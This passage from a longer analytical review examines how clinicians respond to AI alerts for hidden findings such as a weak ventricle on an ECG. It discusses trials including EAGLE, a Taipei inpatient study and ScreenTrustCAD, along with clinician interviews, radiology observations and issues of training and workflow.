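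Excessive distrust of alerts is therefore harder to unlearn than excessive trust. A physician who follows too many alerts gets a series of normal scans and can become more selective, but one who ignores too many gets no scan results that could change her mind. Trust in the absence of an alert is also hard to unlearn, because a reassured physician orders no scan and may discover the mistake only when the patient returns with heart failure.

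Emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test for heart disease show how long such errors can last. Slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research summarise work by Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), who used an algorithm to rank patients by risk. Tests found disease in 52.0% of tested patients in the highest-risk group and 1.6% in the lowest. Among high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, 15.6% had an adverse event within 30 days. Following the algorithm would have cut 62% of existing tests and added 16% new ones. Missing feedback may help explain why doctors did not test some high-risk patients, but they had seen the negative results from low-risk patients and kept testing such patients.

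Endoscopists have a better system for learning to judge polyps by eye. According to the commentary *And Artificial Intelligence Created the Polyps…*, trainees following the European curriculum assess at least 120 very small lesions and compare their judgements with the laboratory results. A hospital could adapt this for AI-ECGs using stored cases. The physician would see a patient's history, ECG and any alert. She would then estimate the chance of a weak ventricle and decide whether to order an echocardiogram before seeing the stored result. The cases would have to come from a random sample of the hospital's patients, including those without alerts, or the exercise would teach her the wrong prevalence.

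No such exercise can give quick feedback on a new five-year forecast. Suppose a doctor sees 200 women, each with a 3% five-year risk of breast cancer according to the tool. If the forecasts are right, she should expect six cancers within five years, but she has about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer. Even if she followed every woman, she could then easily conclude that the tool overstates the risk twofold. Preventive drugs can also make an accurate forecast look wrong, because some women who take them avoid a cancer they would otherwise have developed.

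### Proposals for residency training

Radiology educators have started to write curricula around these problems. Pesapane's 2026 paper, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, lists nine skills, which do not include detecting cancer. They do include asking which patients a model was trained on, knowing that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer, and expecting performance to change between hospitals. These skills are also useful for hidden findings, because a resident can learn them without being able to see what the model detects.

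His first recommendation is to read the image before opening the AI's result, which he says takes the least effort of any protection against anchoring on the AI's answer. In his own simulation with mammograms, however, answering first hardly protected the radiologists from wrong AI advice.

Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, gives a better reason for the same habit. Trainees who use AI from the beginning may never develop certain skills, which she calls "never-skilling", and independent reading gives them practice. Physicians have no skill at seeing a weak ventricle on an ECG that needs protecting, but young physicians still have to learn to estimate the likelihood of heart disease from a patient's symptoms and history, and they need to practice this before an alert appears.

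Wu also wants trainees to see cases where AI failed, and thinks a single lecture on algorithms is not enough. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture and then practiced with a chatbot built into a web application. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* suggests that residents and their teachers go through cases where the algorithm disagreed with expert readers, and record why they would accept or override it. Pesapane recommends writing one line about each disagreement, so that after a year the department knows where its tool fails.

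For hidden findings, the log must include the result of a confirmatory test. It must also include some patients on whom the clinician and the tool agreed, because a list of disagreements leaves out every weak ventricle that both missed.

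## Trials and records of tools in clinical use

Trials in ordinary practice, unlike reader experiments, can measure whether a clinician who receives an alert about a real patient orders the next test. EAGLE, the first large one, tested the Mayo Clinic's model for low ejection fraction. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), Yao and colleagues randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to see the model's results or to work as usual. The trial covered 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG as part of routine care.

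The model analysed the ECGs in both groups, but only the clinicians in the alert group saw its results. The usual-care group therefore shows how often clinicians scan such patients without an alert.

When the model flagged a patient, the clinician received an email suggesting she consider an echocardiogram. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, the patient's record also contained a report with a short description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. If the clinician neither ordered the echocardiogram nor gave a reason for rejecting it, she received follow-up emails. Negative results were also in the record, but she received no email about them.

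### What the alerts changed in EAGLE

Within 90 days, clinicians in the alert group newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% in the usual-care group (odds ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61). They ordered echocardiograms for 19.2% of all their patients, compared with 18.2% in the usual-care group, a difference that could be due to chance. Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

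Only about three of those five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients came from patients the model had flagged. It flagged 6% of patients, and clinicians found a low ejection fraction in 19.5% of flagged patients with alerts and 14.5% without, a difference of three diagnoses per 1,000 patients overall. The other two or so came from patients the model had not flagged, though rounding makes this split approximate. Alerts cannot explain those diagnoses, because clinicians received none for these patients. Chance may explain them, or the trial may have made clinicians think about weak hearts more often.

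Clinicians scanned 49.6% of the flagged patients when they received alerts and 38.1% when they did not, so most of the scans in the alert group would have happened anyway. Of every 100 flagged patients, about 62 would have had no scan under usual care, and the alerts led to a scan for 11 or 12 of them, or nearly one in five. The effect was larger in outpatients. Thao and colleagues report that clinicians scanned 49.2% of outpatients with alerts and 30.5% without, so the alerts led to a scan for about 27% of the outpatients who would otherwise not have had one.

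The trial's figures suggest that scans of the remaining half of flagged patients would have found a low ejection fraction fairly often, so clinicians may have been wrong to skip them. Per 1,000 flagged patients, the alerts led to 115 extra scans and 50 extra diagnoses. About 43% of the extra scans therefore found a low ejection fraction, compared with about 38% of scans in flagged patients under usual care. The additional patients were just as likely to have a low ejection fraction, so clinicians had apparently not been scanning all the likeliest cases already.

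The patients who were not scanned may have been healthier, but they would need to have been much healthier to justify skipping the scan. Even if their rate of low ejection fraction was a quarter of that in the scanned patients, it would be about 10%, twice the 5% threshold used earlier. A higher threshold might be reasonable for an ejection fraction of 50% than for a severely weak ventricle, and some patients may have refused a scan or been too ill to benefit from one. Still, leaving these patients unscanned looks more like under-reliance on the AI than good selection.

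The trial also provides some evidence that clinicians do not become less vigilant when there is no alert. Among patients whom the model did not flag, clinicians in the alert group scanned 17.3%, compared with 17.0% in the usual-care group. This evidence is limited because a clinician had to open the record to see a negative result, and many may never have looked. EchoNext's users on OpenEvidence submit an ECG to get an answer, so they are more likely to notice when it is negative.

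A missing alert can also mean that the program never analysed the ECG. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an FDA-cleared program on 16,000 ECGs from four US health systems. The program could not analyse 2,040 of them, mostly because of signal format and quality. Its sensitivity was 84.5% on the ECGs it could analyse, but 76.5% when the others were included.

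Thao and colleagues report that 95.3% of the patients diagnosed in the EAGLE trial received at least one relevant prescription, so the diagnoses usually led to treatment. The trial did not measure whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026) judged EAGLE and every other randomised study in their review to be at high risk of bias. For trials that randomised whole teams, their main concerns were how researchers identified and recruited participants and measured outcomes. None of the 11 studies they reviewed reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI, overrode it or relied on it. EAGLE's scan orders can substitute for such a measure only because the usual-care group shows how many scans clinicians would have ordered anyway.

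### Which clinicians ordered the scan

Some clinicians acted on EAGLE's alerts much more often than others. *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues, 2022) divided 165 clinicians from the alert group into 41 high adopters and 124 low adopters by how often they ordered an echocardiogram after an alert. High adopters found a low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients, compared with 16.9% for low adopters.

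High adopters were more often nurse practitioners or physician assistants than physicians, and more often worked in family medicine than in internal medicine. They also tended to have less complex patients. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* found no significant difference by age, gender, years of experience or number of patients.

This fits the earlier prediction that clinicians who don't think of themselves as expert ECG readers will defer to the tool more. But differences between their patients could also explain it. An internist whose patient has cancer, failing kidneys and several other problems may have good reasons to put off a heart scan, or may not get to it. A physician assistant seeing an otherwise healthy person has fewer competing tasks. Clinicians described some of these pressures in EAGLE's focus groups, but scan orders alone don't show whether a clinician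 decided against the scan or didn't have time to answer the email.

The doubling of diagnoses is weaker evidence for following alerts than it appears, partly because Rushlow and colleagues defined high adopters as clinicians who ordered more scans, and a clinician cannot diagnose a low ejection fraction without a scan. Clinicians also had only about four flagged patients each on average, so one or two orders could move someone from one group to the other.

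The size of the difference is also suspicious. AuntMinnie's *AI recommendations lead to more diagnoses of low LVEF* reports that high adopters ordered only 35% more echocardiograms for flagged patients. If they made twice as many diagnoses with 35% more scans, each scan was about one and a half times as likely to find low LVEF. Ordering more scans does not normally raise the yield of each one. Either the high adopters were better at choosing whom to scan, or their flagged patients were more likely to have the disease, or the difference was partly due to chance.

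Rushlow and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.62, while the raw percentages give about 2.5. The difference probably comes from adjusting for patient or clinician characteristics. If so, much of the apparent benefit of high adoption came from differences in those characteristics between the groups.

Among patients with negative AI results, the high adopters ordered echocardiograms at about the same rate as the low adopters. This is evidence that the alerts, rather than a general tendency to order more tests, affected the high adopters' decisions.

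### Alerts on hospital wards

A trial in Taiwan produced a similar gain in diagnoses but a different pattern of scans. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, studied 13,631 inpatients at a Taipei hospital whose doctors were not cardiologists. They assigned patients to an alert group or a control group by medical record number. When the model flagged an ECG in the alert group, a warning appeared on the doctor's screen.

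Within 30 days, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction (50% or less) in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the control group (hazard ratio 1.50, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03). The table compares the flagged patients in the two trials. Most of its percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Flagged patients | EAGLE, alert | EAGLE, no alert | Taipei, alert | Taipei, no alert |
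|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 692 | 664 | 629 | 583 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| Low ejection fraction found | 19.5% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| Share of scans that found it | 39% | 38% | 34% | 20% |

In Taipei, doctors who received alerts ordered slightly fewer echocardiograms for flagged patients but still made more diagnoses. They also consulted a cardiologist for 29.3% of flagged patients, compared with 23.5% for doctors who didn't receive alerts. Tsai and colleagues think the consultations helped doctors choose the right patients to scan.

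The published counts partly support this. Per 1,000 flagged patients, the alert group had about 40 extra diagnoses, about 28 of them in patients who had seen a cardiologist. Consulting a cardiologist is a sensible response to a hidden finding. The cardiologist may see no more in the trace than the ward doctor does, but she can examine the patient and knows better which symptoms matter.

However, those 28 extra diagnoses came with only 36 extra scans in patients who saw a cardiologist. That would be a yield of 78%, but even in the alert group, only 37.5% of scans after a consultation found a low ejection fraction. More consultations cannot explain this unless the cardiologists also became much better at choosing which patients to scan. Among flagged patients without a consultation, doctors in the alert group scanned a much smaller share than those in the control group (30.3% compared with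 40.4%) and again found slightly more cases. The warning was the same for every flagged patient, so it is hard to see how it helped doctors choose among them. Chance differences between the two groups of flagged patients may explain some of these results.

Tsai and colleagues decided to analyse consultations only after seeing the data, and they describe the result as a hypothesis. They also changed the main outcome. The original registration specified an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days, in 84,000 patients at several centres. They updated the registry in October 2024, more than a year after the last patients had their ECGs. Most of the extra diagnoses were of ejection fractions between 31% and 40%. Among flagged patients, doctors found 15 cases of 30% or less with alerts and 17 without, so the trial gives no sign that alerts helped find patients with the lowest ejection fractions.

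The alerts did not reduce the share of flagged patients who had neither a consultation nor an echocardiogram, which was 49% in the alert group and 46% in the control group. The doctors had all agreed to take part in the trial, so they were probably more open to the tool than the average doctor. Their patients were already in hospital, where arranging a heart scan should be easier than in primary care. However, a surgeon may reasonably think that a patient recovering from an operation can have the scan later, and the trial did not count scans done after 30 days.

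### Alerts about the risk of death

An alert for a weak ventricle suggests a particular scan, but another group of Taiwanese researchers, including some from the Taipei trial, tested an alert that did not suggest any confirmatory test. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, used a model that predicts from an ECG whether a patient is likely to die. Their trial included 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Physicians in the alert group received a warning when a patient's risk score was higher than 95% of scores in an earlier reference population. About one in ten of these hospital patients scored that high.

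Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care when their physicians saw the alert.

This is the strongest result in favour of acting on a prediction that nobody can check. Eric Topol points out in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had reducing deaths as its main goal. EAGLE did not count deaths as an outcome. The Taipei trial of low-ejection-fraction alerts counted them as a secondary outcome and found no significant difference, with 30-day death rates of 4.3% in the alert group and 4.5% in the control group. The confidence interval runs from a 16% reduction to a 17% increase, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

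The reported mortality benefit may be implausibly large. Among 1,000 patients, there would be about 100 alerts and seven fewer deaths. If all of the benefit was in flagged patients, that is one death avoided for every 14 alerts, which is a lot to expect from a warning message. Cardiac deaths in the high-risk group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which accounts for only about two of the seven, so most of the avoided deaths would have had other causes.

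This is possible because the model's high-risk group also had more deaths from sepsis and cancer. A physician who goes back to a patient after a warning might find an infection or move the patient to intensive care, whatever the ECG had picked up. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully know how the alerts reduced deaths. The upper end of the confidence interval is close to no effect. Several of the researchers may also benefit financially from the algorithm's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. A second trial with the same result would resolve much of this uncertainty.

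If the effect is real, it required the physician only to examine the patient again, not to judge whether the prediction was right. Another examination wastes little time if the alert is false, and it can reveal information that the model didn't have.

### Flags from AI and flags from colleagues

In the ECG trials, the clinician had a prediction and her own knowledge of the patient. In screening mammography, researchers can compare how radiologists respond to AI and to each other. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial led by Karin Dembrower, two radiologists and an AI program assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The main result was that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did.

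Radiologists discussed 5,480 women and recalled 1,348. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the recall rate and the share of recalled women who had cancer, broken down by who or what had flagged the mammogram. The last column is the product of these two figures.

| Flagged by | Recalled after discussion | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 women flagged |
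|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28 |

Radiologists recalled women about a third as often when only the AI had flagged the mammogram as when only a colleague had. Yet among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged only by a colleague. Radiologists seem to have trusted the AI too little, and would have found more cancers by recalling more of the women it flagged.

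That conclusion does not follow from these two numbers alone, because the women the radiologists recalled were not a random sample of those the AI had flagged. Suppose the AI alone flags 1,000 women, and the radiologists recall 46 of them (4.6%) and find about ten cancers (22% of those recalled). Those rates would be the same whether the other 954 women had few cancers or many. If the radiologists picked out the 46 with a convincing sign on the mammogram, the other 954 might include only three cancers, and recalling them all would be a poor use of time. Or the 954 might include 48 cancers, a rate of 5%, which is higher than the rate among women recalled on a colleague's flag.

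The average likelihood of cancer among the women whom the radiologists recalled cannot show how likely it was among those they only just decided not to recall, which is what matters. Dembrower and colleagues also point out that a low recall rate might mean that the signs were less obvious, rather than that radiologists mistrusted the AI.

One comparison in their data is harder to explain this way. When two radiologists flagged a mammogram, the discussion led to a recall 57.2% of the time, compared with 38.6% when one radiologist and the AI flagged it but the other radiologist did not. Yet the radiologists found only 1.4 cancers per 100 women in the first group and 9.7 in the second. Cancer is very unlikely to have been equally common in both groups, because about 19% of the women the radiologists dismissed in the first group would then have had cancer, compared with only 2.5% of those they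 recalled.

So an AI flag that matched a radiologist's suspicion was much better evidence of cancer than a second radiologist's agreement, but it influenced the decision less. Selection could explain part of the difference, for example if nearly all AI flags were either very convincing or plainly wrong, but under-reliance on the AI seems the more natural explanation.

According to the same table, when both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, 39 of every 40 women they recalled turned out not to have cancer. Giving more weight to the AI's negative result would have spared some of these women a recall, but a few cancers would have gone undetected.

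Dembrower and colleagues plan to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative screen, among the women whom the radiologists sent home in ScreenTrustCAD. If these cancers turn out to be common among women whom only the AI flagged, the radiologists dismissed too many. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, have already used this outcome in MASAI, a randomised trial that compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two radiologists.

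Mammograms are only a partial guide to how clinicians handle findings they cannot see, because a radiologist can look at the spot the AI marked and may see the cancer. In one published example, neither radiologist flagged the mammogram of a 55-year-old woman, but the AI gave it a score of 73. After discussion, the radiologists recalled her, and she had a 9 mm invasive cancer that had spread to a lymph node. Someone in the discussion presumably looked again and found the flag believable. A group that recalls patients only when someone can see a reason will reject correct flags about hidden findings along with false ones. The policy will still look sound, because a high proportion of the patients the group recalls will have cancer.

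### Sending the patient straight to another test

Clinics can avoid this by letting the AI score trigger the confirmatory test. In ScreenTrustMRI, another breast screening trial, women were eligible for an MRI scan if radiologists had read their mammograms as negative but AI had rated the women as high-risk. Radiologists did not have to agree that the mammogram looked suspicious. They interpreted the MRI, where a tumour is usually much easier to see.

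Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in the high-risk women who had the MRI than in those who did not. This outcome concerns cancers that screening did not catch early. It does not measure deaths, but it is closer to what patients care about than the number of diagnoses, which tends to rise with more testing and may include cancers that would never have caused harm.

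The comparison shows the value of MRI for women with a high AI score. It does not by itself show how much the AI contributed, because every woman in it had a high score. MRI also finds cancers that mammograms miss in other women, including those doctors might choose because of dense breasts or family history. To measure the value of the score, researchers would have to compare selecting women by score with another way of allocating the same number of scans.

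By a rough estimate, automatic echocardiograms might have found about 69 more cases of low ejection fraction in EAGLE's alert group. Clinicians in that group left 349 flagged patients unscanned, and the estimate assumes the condition was half as common in them as in the patients who were scanned. At Thao and colleagues' price, scanning all 349 would have cost about $630,000, or roughly $9,000 per additional case. Some patients would have missed their scans, though, and clinicians would have had good reasons to cancel others.

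With automatic testing, the people who choose the cut-off, rather than clinicians, judge how much to trust the tool. Unlike an individual clinician, they can adjust the cut-off using the results of hundreds of patients. And because nearly every flagged patient has the confirmatory test, clinicians' choices about whom to scan no longer distort the false-alarm rate.

The rule's weakness is that it does not fit some patients. A clinician may know that a flagged patient had a normal scan at another hospital last month, or does not want treatment whatever the result. Clinicians could use that knowledge if the system ordered the test by default but let them cancel it by giving a reason. Clinicians in EAGLE were also asked for a reason, in follow-up emails, but the default was no scan, so ignoring the emails meant that no scan was ordered.

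### EchoNext in hospital records and in one patient

The largest published record of EchoNext in a hospital population provides little evidence of how clinicians respond to it, because the treating doctors did not see the scores. They scanned about half of the flagged patients in NewYork-Presbyterian's cohort of nearly 85,000 for other reasons. The cohort is therefore comparable to EAGLE's usual-care group, in which clinicians scanned 38.1% of flagged patients without an alert.

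Most of those scans found structural heart disease, but alerts might have been less useful for the flagged patients who had no scan, because doctors had presumably scanned the patients who seemed most ill. EAGLE gives some reason for optimism, because the scans its alerts added found disease about as often as those clinicians would have ordered anyway. But EAGLE used a different model for a narrower condition, and its estimate for the added scans is imprecise.

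The SAGE trial in emergency departments is a better test of what happens when a patient's clinicians receive EchoNext's results. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* listed the program's clinical trials as ongoing in May 2026. Until such a trial has results, the best-known evidence from an emergency department is the story of the man who received a heart transplant after EchoNext flagged his ECG.

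This single case shows that such alerts can change a patient's care.

The case does not show how often this happens. He could have been one of 20 patients flagged that month or one of 2,000, and the other patients' scans could have found disease in most of them or in none. Newspapers rarely report on patients called back for a normal echocardiogram, or on patients with weak hearts whom the program cleared. Judging the tool would require the number of ECGs it analysed, the number of alerts and follow-up scans, the results of those scans, and some count of the cases it missed.

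Bollmann and colleagues describe a retrospective test of a different model, which gives an idea of what those numbers might be. The test covered 1,606 patients who came to an emergency department with breathlessness. About 40% of the alerts for an ejection fraction of 35% or less were correct, and about 3% of the patients without an alert also had an ejection fraction that low. At those rates, about six in ten breathless patients whom a hospital called back after an alert would not have the condition. Most physicians would probably accept that, given how dangerous a very weak heart is, but they could not have learned the rate from the case alone.

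The case also does not show what would have happened without the alert. With an ejection fraction of 10%, the man was unlikely to stay well for long on asthma medicine. He might have returned within days and had the same scan, or he might have died at home. Estimating how much the alert helped requires a comparison with similar patients whose doctors received no alert.

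## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

EAGLE's records show that half of the flagged patients did not get an echocardiogram, but not why. For *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, Barry and colleagues interviewed 29 of the trial's physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, mostly in focus groups. They chose the five care teams that had ordered echocardiograms most often after alerts and the five that had done so least often. To keep the conversations candid, neither the interviewers nor the clinicians knew which of the two groups a team was in.

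The two kinds of team said much the same things. Attitudes could still decide who orders the scan, since the teams may not have differed much in their tendency to order it. If half of the trial's 120 teams received alerts, each had about 12 flagged patients. If every team had the same 50% chance of scanning each one, the five teams with the lowest scan rates would have scanned about a quarter of their flagged patients by chance alone, and the five with the highest about three-quarters.

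All 29 clinicians could correctly describe what the tool did, and most saw some value in it. Their complaints about particular alerts are more informative than their general opinion of AI.

### Doubts about whether the alert was right

One clinician thought alerts for patients with known heart disease made no sense and "started almost disregarding" them after the first couple. If those patients' weak ventricles were already on record, the alerts were redundant. If the patients had another heart disease, such as blocked arteries, the alerts were more likely than usual to be right, because such patients are more likely to have a weak ventricle. The clinician had not seen the tool make a mistake in either case.

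Another clinician received only three alerts and knew all three patients well. One patient had end-stage liver failure, and the clinician immediately doubted that the alert was valid, then wondered aloud whether it might be correct. Even a correct alert may not be worth following, since a dying patient may gain nothing from a heart scan. Other clinicians said that cancer treatment came first. A researcher who counts scan orders would record all of these as overrides, although some of the clinicians did not dispute the prediction.

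The clinicians also lacked guidance on how old a patient's normal echocardiogram could be before it stopped being a good reason to dismiss an alert.

Physicians disagree about whether they need better explanations to trust an AI's accuracy. Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, interviewed 12 Stockholm physicians, none of whom had used an AI-ECG. Some wanted to know which part of the trace the algorithm had used. Others compared it to troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, which physicians trust without understanding the chemistry. Allgårdh and colleagues cite the same physician for both views. This may be an error, or it may show that physicians' opinions about a tool they haven't used are not very firm.

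Another Stockholm physician wanted stronger evidence of atrial fibrillation than an AI's prediction, but thought the answer alone might be enough for other findings, as it is with a blood test for inflammation. This distinction is sensible because physicians can check for atrial fibrillation on the ECG themselves.

Most of the 23 British clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) said they would not need a future AI to explain its results as long as it was accurate. One emergency physician wanted to know less, because there was already too much to take in. Yet most of those interviewed distrusted the conventional software that already prints a diagnosis on ECGs. One junior doctor had been "terrified" when it reported a major heart attack that the doctor could not find on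 the trace.

In *Barriers, facilitators and strategies for the implementation of artificial intelligence‐based electrocardiogram interpretation*, Arends, McCormick and colleagues (2025) report a similar ranking from a three-round Dutch survey. The 25 people who completed all three rounds included cardiologists, nurses and ambulance staff. They rated poor performance the most important of four barriers to using AI-ECGs, and ranked explainability ninth among 12 things that would help. All 25 were open to using the technology, but only one had used it. Another 15 people dropped out, and those who stayed were probably keener than most.

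The British clinicians distrusted their ECG software partly because they had seen it report things that were not on the trace. They could not judge an AI-ECG's accuracy that way when it predicted findings they could not see on the trace. A Dutch general practitioner said they would instead trust an algorithm that a clinical guideline recommended, because nobody can check the evidence for every tool individually.

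Clinicians who have used a predictive tool also care little about how it works, but they want to verify its output. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. None fully understood the model, and they did not think understanding its reasoning in a particular case would change their decisions. However, after early feedback, its developers had made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. By then, a clinician could check for sepsis at the bedside.

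Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. The clinicians named evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis. Clinicians on a hospital ward can learn within days that they were wrong to dismiss a sepsis alert, but they rarely learn this so quickly after dismissing an AI-ECG alert.

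*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that nurses using another sepsis model often waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to call a physician. Waiting for verifiable signs delays the response to sepsis somewhat, but it would defeat the purpose of detecting a weak ventricle early, because the signs are the breathlessness and swollen ankles that early detection should prevent.

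### Checking the AI in three radiology departments

Observing clinicians at work can show what they do when an AI contradicts them, which interviews about future tools cannot. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. They studied 40 radiologists in three departments, each with its own AI tool. One tool detected lung nodules, another detected breast cancer, and the third estimated bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, which helps doctors decide whether to give growth hormone.

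In every department, radiologists formed their own judgement before opening the AI's result. The result came without an explanation and usually differed from theirs.

| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | Circles on the scan | Marks on the mammogram | An age in years and months |
| What the radiologist could examine | Many thin CT slices, with adjustable contrast, and earlier scans | Eight mammogram views, earlier mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images |
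| Effect on her diagnosis | She regularly changed it | She mostly ignored the AI | She rarely changed it |

The chest radiologists treated each circle as a reason to examine that spot again. They scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether a white dot continued, like a blood vessel, or stopped abruptly, like a nodule. They changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One radiologist found three circles on spots he had not reported. After checking each, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another recognised two marks as bits of bone. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". It took extra time, and radiologists had to be willing to find that they had been wrong.

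The breast radiologists read images from over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each patient. They glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed those on tissue they had already judged harmless. If the AI left a suspicious spot unmarked, they did not take that as a reason to cancel a biopsy. They complained that the AI marked all kinds of harmless calcium deposits, so another careful look seemed a poor use of their time.

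The bone-age radiologists had more trouble finding anything to check. One judged a boy's bone age to be between eight and nine, while the AI put it close to ten. She rechecked the X-ray and the reference book, saw nothing new, and kept her answer. The book has one standard image for each year of age, but the AI gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months. A radiologist asked how anyone could be that precise, and she had no answer.

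All three departments were positive about new technology, so attitudes do not explain the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that it depends on whether the tool reduces the radiologist's uncertainty, how much time she has, and how much she can investigate with her images. All three factors favoured the chest department, so comparing the departments cannot show how much each one matters.

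Lebovitz and colleagues did not have the patients' long-term outcomes, so it is also unclear whether the other two departments were wrong to ignore their tools. In published tests, the bone-age tool's results had matched radiologists' judgments of whether a child's development was normal in over 95% of cases, so many disagreements about the exact number of months may not have affected treatment.

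Still, the observations suggest that accuracy alone is not enough to get clinicians to use a tool. All three tools had good published results, but two departments made little use of them. This conflicts with the view of a leader of AI research at the hospital, who, much like the British clinicians, thought explanations were unnecessary if a tool performed well.

A physician who rereads an ordinary-looking ECG will probably reach the same answer as she did the first time, much like the bone-age radiologist. The hospital had not installed the heat maps available for the bone-age tool. These might have helped more than heat maps on an ECG would, because radiologists already know which bones in the hand best indicate age.

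### Time, emails and unread instructions

*Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes how EAGLE's designers spent four months developing the report that clinicians would see, working with staff from primary care, cardiology, emergency medicine and anaesthesiology. The designers observed clinicians at work, revised a series of prototypes, and tested the result with five clinicians on real patient data. Clinicians rarely opened the report once the trial began.

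Clinicians read the alerts in emails that arrived outside the patient's record and had no link to it. They did not know that security, FDA rules and technical obstacles had made this necessary. They also received reminders, and some lost track of which alerts they had already dealt with. The emails came when the patient was not there. One clinician said that ordering the scan during a visit would have been easy, but that an alert at any other time meant an extra half-hour phone call.

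The training did not help much. Clinicians remembered hearing about the tool in meetings and emails but had forgotten the details by the time an alert came. They had no time to read the training packet, and one had not seen the video. Another said the report was probably in the wrong place if finding it required a video and a half-hour lecture.

Clinicians who seldom opened the report even after an alert probably saw very few negative results. This further weakens EAGLE's evidence that getting no alert did not make them less vigilant.

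For *From resistance to reliance* (2026), Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, all with some experience of AI. All 18 said that speed affected whether they would use a tool, and 17 named accuracy or reliability as a reason to trust it. Only nine mentioned transparency, and most did not want full technical details. They wanted to understand AI about as well as they understand an MRI scanner, enough to notice when something has gone wrong.

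Three of the radiologists would accept some delay if it helped patients, but two would not use even a very accurate program if it slowed them down much. Three would tolerate false alarms if they could check them quickly, as with a suspected blood clot in the lung. That tolerance may not extend to hidden findings, because checking those false alarms means another appointment and another bill.

Extra work can discourage clinicians from using an AI tool. In a British trial, researchers gave general practices a stethoscope with AI that detects signs of heart failure and other heart conditions. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. Mihir Kelshiker, who co-led the study, said it added steps to routine care and fitted poorly with electronic records. Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled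 stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* reports that the technology worked well but did not significantly increase heart failure diagnoses overall.

Two-thirds of the people the AI flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it, which may also have discouraged some doctors from using the AI. A one-in-three chance of heart failure easily justifies a scan, but a doctor who mostly hears about normal results may not feel that it does.

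### Whose result it is

In EAGLE, the alert always went to the patient's primary care clinician, even when someone else had ordered the ECG, such as in the emergency department or before surgery. The primary care clinician then had to ignore the alert or tell a colleague something the colleague might already know. One clinician passed on a warning about a patient whom cardiologists were already treating in hospital. Showing this clinician which heartbeat had triggered the alert would not have settled who should act on it.

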